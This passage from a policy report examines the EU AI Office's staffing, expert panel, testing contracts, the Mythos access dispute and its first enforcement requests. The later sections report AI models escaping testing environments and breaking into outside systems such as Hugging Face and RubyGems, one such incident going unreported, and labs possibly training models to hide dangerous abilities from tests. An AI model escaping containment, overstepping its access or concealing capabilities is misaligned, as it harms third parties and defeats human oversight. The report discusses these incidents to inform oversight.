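| Technical contractors | Build and run tests, report on new risks | About January 2026 | The Commission, under a €9.08 million tender |
| Joint Research Centre | Supply researchers, help run the panel | Existed before the Office | The Commission |
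| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Advise on cybersecurity | Existed before the Office | The EU, through the agency's own budget |
| Evaluators hired by labs | Test models and report the results | August 2025, under the Code | The labs |
| Other governments' AI institutes | Share testing methods | Already cooperating | Each government |
| New EU evaluation capacity | Test models independently | Planned for 2027 | The Commission is to support its creation |

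### Sixty part-time experts

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the Scientific Panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. Members can advise the Office on which models carry systemic risk and how to test them. They can also help national authorities that ask for support, and the Commission can appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

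The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight fields. The fields include cyberattacks, loss of control and the measurement of computing power. At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and none of these countries can have more than three. The EU's staff rules also call for recruitment on a broad geographical basis but set no such numbers.

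All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, according to the European Commission's list of members. Eleven of the 60 members come from outside the favoured group of countries, one fewer than the maximum. They include Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code, and researchers from the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The citizenship rule would normally bar them from the Office's own staff.

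The Commission pays panel members only for tasks that the Office has requested. For each task it may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. The Regulation refers to the Commission's general rules on paying experts and doesn't set a daily rate or a number of paid days. Members can also start work on their own initiative, but the Regulation doesn't provide for paying them for it. This keeps the panel cheap, but the Office can't count on much unpaid time from people who have other jobs.

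Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their current investments, relevant interests of close relatives, and any jobs, consulting and research funding from the previous five years. The Commission publishes these declarations. Former lab employees can join. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. That seems sensible, since they know what evidence a lab is likely to have.

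The panel is less independent of the Office, which runs its secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre. The Commission chooses the rapporteurs after consulting the chair, and Alessandro Abate, the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, is listed as a member. These ties matter little when the panel assesses a model, but they could matter if it wanted to criticise the Office for failing to act.

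### The power to raise an alert

The panel's strongest power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the Office about a particular model. It can do so if it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers over the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission may also designate the model as carrying systemic risk.

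An alert needs the votes of more than half the panel's members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it asks for more information first, the two weeks begin only once the alert is complete. The Office can disagree with the panel, but it would be in an awkward position if it dismissed a warning from 31 scientists and the model later caused harm.

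If a rapporteur wants confidential documents from a lab, a third of the panel's members must authorise the request, and the Office can still refuse it. Only the rapporteur and contributors may see what the lab sends, so most members would have to vote on an alert without having read the confidential material. The panel is therefore probably best placed to raise alerts about dangers already visible in public research or known incidents.

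On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, and how well people can monitor models. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no alert.

### Why the panel started so late

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, 22 months after the AI Act entered into force and two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission had taken seven months to adopt the Regulation needed for the panel, and three more to open the call for members. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) announced the call on 16 June 2025, with a deadline of 14 September. Selection took another eight and a half months, the longest stage.

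The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), which announced the appointments, doesn't explain the wait. Choosing 60 people who together met the requirements on expertise, nationality and gender was harder than choosing the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs, which took the Office only weeks. The Commission also had to check everyone's interests. But these requirements had been public since March 2025, and the Commission could have opened the call that spring.

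The delay made little difference to alerts, because the Commission had no powers to respond to one before August 2026. But it also left the Office without the panel's advice on testing and classifying models for the first ten months that providers' duties applied. According to the Commission, the panel had only "recently" held its first meeting when enforcement began.

### Nine million euros of testing

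In April 2025, The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the Office would soon seek contractors through a €9.08 million tender on AI safety. Five of the six lots each cover a type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, such as harm to democratic processes. The sixth is for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

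The European Union's tender notice specifies much the same work for each of the five risks. Contractors hold workshops with the Office to describe how a model could cause harm and at what threshold the risk becomes serious. They then build new tests, add suitable public ones and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. They also brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents. When the Office needs a more complex evaluation, it can order red-teaming (adversarial testing) or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model.

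The new tests are to be private to the Commission. This is useful because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, or to avoid showing a dangerous ability. But the secrecy makes progress hard for outsiders to judge, since a contractor could deliver a very good test without publishing anything about it.

BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that bids were due by 25 August 2025, three weeks after the duties for providers began. The Digital Europe Programme funds the tender.

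FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names two partners, SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp provide further expertise as subcontractors. The work will last three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the harmful manipulation lot, where it will do red-teaming.

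Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had earlier helped the Office prepare the Code, so it already knew the text the Office will use to judge many companies. The new project began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028. FAR.AI and SecureBio announced their contract at the start of February 2026, which suggests that their project began at about the same time.

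Those announcements describe only what the contractors will do. Some of the work should have been quick, though, because SecureBio (2026) is adapting existing evaluations for the Commission, including its Virology Capabilities Test. It is also building new evaluations, and it will measure how human experts perform so that the Office can compare a model's score with theirs.

The tender is worth about €3 million a year for three years. The Commission estimates that a contract agent costs €101,000 a year, so the same money would pay for about 30 of them, equal to three-quarters of the AI Safety unit's staff. The average lot is worth about €500,000 a year, and six organisations share the lot on CBRN threats. Unless that lot is far larger than average, it pays for roughly one full-time specialist at each organisation, before the cost of computing or of participants in uplift studies.

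### Help from other EU bodies

Under its founding Decision, the Office partners with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which is hosted by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science department. The transparency centre opened in 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act. It examines how online platforms' algorithms work, for example how they choose which posts people see.

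Borrowing a JRC researcher is simpler than hiring a contractor because the Commission doesn't need a tender and its confidentiality rules already apply. The centre's experience should help the Office supervise AI in very large platforms, one of the tasks the Office gained from the Omnibus. The centre is less obviously suited to testing whether a language model can help someone make a pathogen, and its staff already have to examine the platforms.

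ENISA supports DG CONNECT and its cybersecurity unit, Agence Europe reported. It also has a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum, where companies, civil society and academics advise on the AI Act. Its expertise in cyberattacks could help the Office judge whether a model adds much to what attackers can already do.

In July 2026 the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also tasked ENISA and the JRC with building a secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence by the end of the year. The platform won't give the Office a laboratory for supervising models. Participants will bring their own access to models and pay their own costs, and the plan specifies that the platform is not for checking compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, but the Office cannot assume that it may use such access to build a case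 against the lab that offered it.

### Evaluators abroad and at home

The EU belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Christoph reports that the network is developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. These could save the Office from having to design every test itself, and a lab would find it harder to dismiss a method that several governments accept. But shared methods don't give the Office access to another government's confidential results. A lab that voluntarily lets the British institute test its model may object if the institute shares the findings with a regulator that can fine the lab.

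The Office also gets outside expertise through the Code, which requires providers of the most advanced models to use qualified independent evaluators in some cases and to send any available reports from them to the Office with the Model Report. The Office pays nothing for this work, but the provider generally chooses the evaluator and decides how much time and access it gets, so the Office's staff still have to check whether the tests were demanding enough.

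There is no settled standard for who counts as a qualified external evaluator. The European Commission has invited experts to a workshop on their independence and qualifications. In its Action Plan, the Commission promised to propose criteria and acknowledged that most leading organisations testing models before release are based outside the EU.

The planned EU evaluation capacity is meant to change that. The Commission will hold a dedicated call to establish it and expects it to be operational in 2027 (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It must cover cybersecurity and will assess labs' safeguards as well as what their models can do. The evaluators would help the labs comply with the Code and help the Office supervise the labs. That could create a conflict of interest if the evaluators come to depend on the labs for money or access.

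### What the Office can't hand over

The CBRN contractors can design a test of a model's laboratory knowledge, run it and explain the score. If a new model scores higher than most virologists, someone at the Office still has to decide whether the result matters for the law.

That decision starts before the test, when staff have to choose which danger to investigate and how strong the evidence must be. The contractors can propose thresholds in their workshops, but deciding how much extra help a model may give a would-be attacker is partly a political question. If no one at the Office understands the subject well enough to challenge the proposal, the contractor in effect makes the decision.

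After a contractor tests a model, the Office's staff have to judge the result. A model with a high score may know a great deal about viruses and still be of little use to someone without a laboratory. A low score can also mislead if the testers used the model badly. The model's developer will raise such points, especially if the Commission relies on the evaluation to order a fix. The Office needs at least one person who can read the contractor's report as critically as the developer's scientists will.

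Protecting secrets also takes staff time. An evaluation may require access to a lab's unreleased model, and the results may show which questions produce dangerous answers. Each additional organisation with access is another place this material could leak from. The panel's rules therefore let the Office refuse to share a lab's documents with a member if it foresees a security risk, and require it to provide a secure way to read them.

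The Commission makes the legal decision itself and must defend it in court. It can call on an outside expert to explain a test, but it can't shift responsibility to a contractor if the court rejects its reasoning.

Outside help creates work for the Office as well as saving it. Staff attend the workshops, read the briefings and check what the contractors deliver. They also have to process the panel's alerts and national authorities' requests for the panel's help, each within two weeks. If managing each of the six lots took a third of one person's time, the tender alone would occupy two of the roughly 40 people in the AI Safety unit. That would still be worthwhile, because the Office would get the work of several specialist teams in return.

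The strongest argument for contractors is the range of skills they offer. The Office may need a virologist for a few weeks, then a specialist in nuclear materials, and has little reason to employ both permanently. Contractors also give it access to people it couldn't hire because of their citizenship or salary. FAR.AI and SecureBio, for example, are both American.

Contracting can take longer than hiring, which weakens the case for using contractors to save time. About nine months passed between the announcement of the tender and the start of work, while hiring a technology specialist could take about six. But contractors arrive with teams and existing tests, so they should be useful sooner once they start. The Commission can also act faster when it already has a framework contract, as it did for the Code's logistics.

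The Office will find it hard to avoid depending on a small group of organisations. Christoph says the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even thinner than the Office's own unit. SecureBio had already won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An evaluator gains valuable experience by working for several governments, but if its tests have a blind spot, those governments may miss the same danger.

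A small field also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, is a member of the Scientific Panel. The Commission presumably wanted him partly for his knowledge, but his tie to FAR.AI should keep him away from any panel task that involves judging its tests. Evaluators may also hope for work from the labs, especially now that the Code expects labs to use outside testers. The Office can require evaluators to disclose such ties, but excluding everyone who has them could leave it with very few people to ask.

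The current arrangements are also temporary. The panel's first term ends in June 2028, and the contracts run until about the end of that year. A case the Office opens in 2027 could easily still be in court after that, so staff need to learn how the contractors' tests work while the contractors can still teach them.

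## Was the Office ready when the obligations began in August 2025?

Little of that outside help existed on 2 August 2025, when the duties for model providers began. Research groups and consultancies were still bidding for the testing contracts, the Scientific Panel was ten months away, and the AI Safety unit had no permanent head. But the law did not yet require the Office to test models or build cases. Companies needed guidance and someone to talk to, and the Office provided most of that a few days before the duties began. Its record over the following year is harder to defend. Large companies neglected a duty that outsiders could check remotely, and EU bodies spent months trying to get access to a model with alarming hacking abilities.

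### Three documents in July

The Commission's powers over model providers started a year after the obligations did, as the law firm DLA Piper notes on its blog Technology's Legal Edge. During that year, which began on 2 August 2025, a lab could break the law and the Commission could not formally demand documents from it.

The fair test of the Office's readiness in August 2025 is whether a company that wanted to comply could find out how. Most of the information it needed came out in the last few weeks before the obligations began.

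| What companies needed | When it appeared | Days before the duties began |
|---|---|---|
| The Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | 23 |
| Guidelines on who has duties | 18 July 2025 | 15 |
| Template for the training summary | 24 July 2025 | 9 |
| The Commission's opinion that the Code was adequate | 1 August 2025 | 1 |
| The AI Act Service Desk, a help desk for companies | Autumn 2025 | None |

The guidelines addressed whether a company had any duties at all. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), they explain which models count as general-purpose, when an open-source developer is exempt, and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, which happens only if the modification is significant. OpenAI and Google already knew that the law covered them, but a smaller firm that had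 retrained an open model for its own customers might have needed the guidelines badly, and it had 15 days to read them and act.

The template mattered more in law because the AI Act requires providers to summarise their training data on a form supplied by the AI Office, so no company could properly finish its summary before the form existed. According to the European Commission, the Office consulted on the template from 30 July to 18 September 2024. It then took ten months to publish the final version in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Office had released a preliminary structure in early 2025, however, and the law firm Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* advised providers to start gathering information on that basis.

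Even so, nine days was very little time. The final template requires a company to list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it scraped from them, and MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that developers were unsure of the requirement's scope. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* notes that a provider must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, two weeks after the template appeared.

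The late documents did less harm than the table suggests because companies had until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. Only companies releasing a new model in late summer 2025 were truly short of time.

Before the August duties began, about 50 European firms, including Siemens, ASML and the French AI lab Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to the whole timetable, according to the think tank CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025). Virkkunen signalled she was open to delays. More than 40 experts, along with the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, urged the Commission to hold firm, as did 52 civil society groups. The Commission kept the date for model providers. The companies had a good argument, because the Code had missed its own deadline, and a less stubborn Commission might have accepted it.

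The contact channel was the weakest part of the preparation. In July the Commission had named the Service Desk among the tools that would help providers comply, but CFG reported that it launched only in the autumn. Until then, a company without existing contacts at the Office had no dedicated help desk. For formal submissions such as incident reports and Model Reports, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs companies to EU SEND, a secure platform. Companies that haven't signed the Code also use it to explain how else they intend to comply.

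### Supervision by invitation

In the first year, the Commission "expected" providers to collaborate informally with the Office's technical staff. In return, it promised to work closely with providers, especially those that had signed the Code, to help them comply. A company that declined a meeting faced no penalty but risked some ill will and perhaps closer attention later.

In December 2026, Andreas Mätzler, who founded Prighter, a firm that represents foreign AI providers in the EU, described the Office's approach before August 2026 as "very cooperative" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office apparently expected companies to use the year to prepare. By Mätzler's account, when it sent its first formal requests in August 2026, it expected companies to have checked whether their models carried systemic risk, drafted their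 documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to meet its three chapters.

Mätzler is well placed to judge, but his clients had good reason to like a supervisor without powers. "Cooperative" could equally describe staff who knew the models well and gave useful advice or staff who asked for very little.

Knowing how many Model Reports the Office received, and how many its staff had time to read closely, would help settle whether it was ready. But companies send these reports confidentially, so outsiders can't count them or notice when one is missing. By contrast, the law requires companies to publish the training summary.

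### The summaries that didn't appear

By December 2025 OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major new models in the EU without a proper summary of their training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). The three companies, all signatories of the Code, had instead each published a short passage about the data in the model's technical documentation. OpenAI's passage for GPT-5 mentions public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers, but names no datasets or websites.

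Open Future, which campaigns for open access to data and culture, suspected that the companies were stalling, each waiting for a competitor to publish a full summary first. None would face consequences before August 2026. The companies may also have been reluctant to admit that they had all trained on much the same material, nearly everything they could find online.

Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission questioned whether leading companies were complying, since their disclosures remained vague. Its doubts had little visible effect at first. On 24 March 2026, almost eight months after the duty began, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that four providers had published a summary. All their models were small, open-source or both.

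The count came from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its method for grading the documents. In August 2026 the group counted again and found 39 summaries, though it thought another 20 models still lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AI Accountability Lab, 2026). The growth is smaller than it looks, because the March figure is the number of companies and the August figure is the number of documents. The researchers also found summaries very hard to locate and may have missed some in March. But the change is too large for that to explain all of it, and many companies evidently published because enforcement was about to start.

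The published summaries were mostly mediocre, typically earning a C for transparency and between a C and a D for usefulness. No provider listed the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without specifying which version they had used, so a publisher can't find out whether its pages were included. OpenAI had published a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6 but not for the Sol version. The researchers found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

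The late and confusing template may be partly to blame. But the highest grades in AI Accountability Lab's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, belong to small developers such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. They work mostly with open data and have less to hide, which makes the form easier to complete. Still, it is hard to believe that Google lacked the staff to do what Pleias did. The table now includes summaries for Mistral Large 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, two of the models Open Future had complained about. If the March count was right, both summaries came months late.

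A shortage of staff at the Office doesn't explain the missing documents well. Although grading a summary takes some skill, checking whether one exists takes a few minutes, and a small academic team did this for the whole industry. The Office couldn't fine anyone in that year, but it could presumably have published a list of models without a summary. This would have taken very little work and embarrassed several signatories. The Office seems to have preferred to keep relations friendly.

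### Mythos

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 put much more pressure on the Office. The model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in software that the internet depends on. It was also the first to complete all 32 steps of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic decided against a public release and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. About 200 organisations, including the US government, eventually had access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

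The British institute published its own test results within six days of the announcement, and two days later the British government wrote to business leaders about the risk. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, compared this favourably with Brussels, where the post of scientific adviser was still vacant and the Office's experts were several levels below the politicians who would have to act. Farrell thought the experts themselves were very good, and proposed giving them a direct line to Virkkunen and to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. According to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Politico reported in April that some officials at the Office considered it understaffed and too low in the EU hierarchy to respond to a major crisis.

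EU officials received information about the model but not access to it. Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026) reported that by 4 May Commission representatives had met Anthropic and received a technical briefing on the model's hacking abilities. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, head of the Office, told a European Parliament committee that its talks with Anthropic had not produced access. She also described the Office's "analysis of the model", which must have relied on the briefing and on whatever Anthropic had published or sent. Anthropic did not attend the hearing, reportedly citing the short notice.

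Sioli's main reassurance was that the Commission's enforcement powers would begin on 2 August (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*).

Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP from the conservative ECR group, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen's written reply, which Agence Europe reported in June, gave the Office's staff numbers. She added that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the powers began in August. Staff numbers and legal powers don't show whether the Office's staff could test a model like Mythos once they had it, which was the harder part of Müller's question.

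In May, OpenAI offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model, and The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the company was sharing it with the AI Office, businesses and governments. Anthropic was slower to offer access to Mythos, and Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco at the end of May to ask for it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic then offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which has no power to fine a lab. The two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure on European premises or systems, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

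In June, before they had finished, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on national security grounds to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the preview version. ENISA had probably been promised access but not yet received it, although Constantin's article describes the agency as cut off. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

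The Commerce Department soon lifted the restrictions, and on 14 July an Anthropic employee, Donny Greenberg, answered MEPs' questions in Parliament (IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). On 10 September, the Commission announced that ENISA had access to a newer version, Mythos 5. Selected partners had by then been using that version for three months (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026), and five months had passed since the first announcement.

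AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman credited the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The new powers, which had begun five weeks earlier, may have helped in the background, but the cybersecurity agency that received the model does not hold them.

### Was it the powers or the people?

The Commission explained the Mythos episode by saying, correctly, that its powers had not yet started. A formal request would have put Anthropic in a much more difficult position, although the company might have argued that a preview for selected partners was not yet on the EU market. The training summary it has since published for Mythos Preview weakens that argument a little. But the British institute had no powers either, and it had results within a week. It had a much larger technical team and a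 record of testing models before release. A lab that shares a model with such a team can expect to learn something about its own product. The AI Office, still without a scientific adviser, probably had less to offer.

The British method also has a weakness, in that the institute could do nothing when labs withheld new models from it that September. Legal powers would not have solved everything for Brussels either, because in June an American company could not have obeyed both a European demand for access and a US order to refuse it.

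Supporters of the timetable saw the year without enforcement as a sensible transition. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes it as a "grace period" for providers to work with the Office and meet the standards. The Office needed the time at least as much, to hire staff and bring in its panel and contractors. If its enforcement powers had started in August 2025, it would have had only a couple of dozen technology specialists, with nobody permanently in charge of them, to oversee some of the best-funded companies in the world. It might have managed to request documents, but it seems very unlikely that it could have produced an evaluation that would survive in court.

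Critics can use the same facts to argue that the Office was short of staff that year. The officials who spoke to Politico evidently thought so, and they were in a position to know. The shortage had few visible consequences until Mythos because the Office had no power to open cases and so could not fall behind on them. In the meantime, nobody could make companies meet their legal duties, and the one duty that outsiders could check went largely unmet until the last months.

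The critics are right about the staff shortage, but it doesn't explain everything that went wrong. More evaluators would have helped with Mythos, but they would not have made companies produce their training summaries, which arrived when fines became possible. Getting those summaries sooner would have required either enforcement powers or more willingness to criticise companies in public.

Later enforcement also can't fully make up for the delay. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began. If OpenAI's own tests had missed a serious risk in that model, the Office could have asked about it at any time, but it couldn't have required an answer until August 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6.

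## What has the Office done with its enforcement powers since August 2026?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies for information and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of the two labs could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson answered that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation of any model, a formal proceeding or a fine.

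The Office sent its first requests sooner than the Commission had under the Digital Services Act. But the incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing, which extra staff can't settle.

### Who can report a problem

By the time its enforcement powers began, the Office had opened several channels for people outside it to report possible breaches. According to the European Commission, one tool takes complaints about AI systems the Office supervises, such as a lab's own chatbot. Another is for whistleblowers who work with providers of systems or models. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel. The Office promises to keep everything it receives confidential.

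Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or company use the complaint tool, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. However, the tool only covers complaints about systems, not the models inside them. A novelist who suspects that a lab trained its model on pirated copies of her books has no dedicated complaint form unless she also builds products on that model. She can still write to the Office or to the copyright contact that signatories of the Code must name. The gap is odd because authors and publishers are among the people most likely to notice a breach of the copyright duties.

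Complaints about most other AI systems should go to national authorities. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission whom to contact, but 高 notes that only eight had done so by March 2026. Some complaints will therefore probably reach Brussels by mistake. The Commission is recruiting operations specialists to sort them, but they won't start until 2027, so existing staff must do it for now.

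### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. The 24 August date comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers. Virkkunen described the requests on 26 August in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had contacted dozens of companies, as reported in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

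One set of requests, about safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how they protect their models and physical infrastructure to prevent a person or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

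In the other strand, on copyright and transparency, the Commission contacted more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said these were developers that hadn't published the form about their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. This was a sensible place for the Office's small team to start, because staff could detect such a breach without testing anything.

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts "more than 30" recipients in total, in the United States, Europe and Asia. This fits Euractiv's account if nearly every recipient got the copyright questions and a smaller group also got safety questions. Mätzler supports that reading, reporting that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

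Virkkunen didn't initially name any recipients, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. A lab that had cooperated during the year without enforcement could apparently avoid a formal request, at least in this round. In October she told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Chinese recipients matter because large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba haven't signed the Code, so the Office gets no regular reports from them.

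The document was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a simple request is the milder of two forms. A company can't lie in its reply, but the Commission must adopt a formal decision before it can fine the company for not replying. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Commission has therefore started with the milder form, which leaves companies some room to delay.

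Mätzler thinks the Office "has done its homework", though he sells compliance services and a formidable regulator is good for that business.

### How the EU learned of the incidents

Two disclosures in July gave the Office its first difficult case. OpenAI said that its models had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Both disclosures came before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to demand an explanation. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had stayed silent about the Hugging Face intrusion.

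Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. But according to 高, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act with Tudorache, said the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both could be right. Providers send incident reports to the Office in confidence, so an MEP would normally hear of an incident only once the company had made it public.

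For supervision, it matters whether OpenAI notified the Office before the blog post appeared, because the Office would have learned little from a later notice that it couldn't already read online. Under the Code, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI could have met the deadline and still told the public first.

The Office never received the report that the Act required on an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI's models had escaped a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. By September the Commission had admitted that OpenAI failed to file the report, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). A missing report is a more serious problem than a late notice, because the Office has few other ways to learn what happens in a lab's internal tests. More evaluators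 in Brussels would probably not have noticed the incident, but an OpenAI employee could have reported it through the whistleblower tool, which was already open in May.

### From voluntary documents to formal questions

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, said it was "high time" for such providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. The Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A week after Regnier's remarks, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

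OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

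Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as "investigating" both labs. That is true in the everyday sense, but it doesn't necessarily mean the Commission has opened a formal proceeding, because it can request information without one.

In November the news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked the two labs for additional information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the questions:

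- how many incidents had happened;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the labs had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- whether, as some reports suggested, new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg dates the requests about the incidents to October and also mentions questions about organisations in the EU. Rapporteur may therefore have described the October requests in more detail, or the Commission may have sent another round. Either way, more than two months after the disclosures, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, with good reason, since OpenAI had already left one out. The question about monitoring is more ambitious, because the Office can use the answer only if someone there understands how a lab checks a model's behaviour and why that might stop working.

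### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers argued in October that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Office's powers. The definition of a general-purpose model also supports this reading, because it excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release.

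Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". A toy safety law, similarly, regulates toys on sale and mostly doesn't cover prototypes in the factory. This case is harder because the unreleased models got into other people's systems.

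The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply from a model's main pre-training run until the provider retires it. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support, since it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research itself. OpenAI's notice under the Act is consistent with the Commission's reading, though a company may report an incident out of caution without accepting that it had to.

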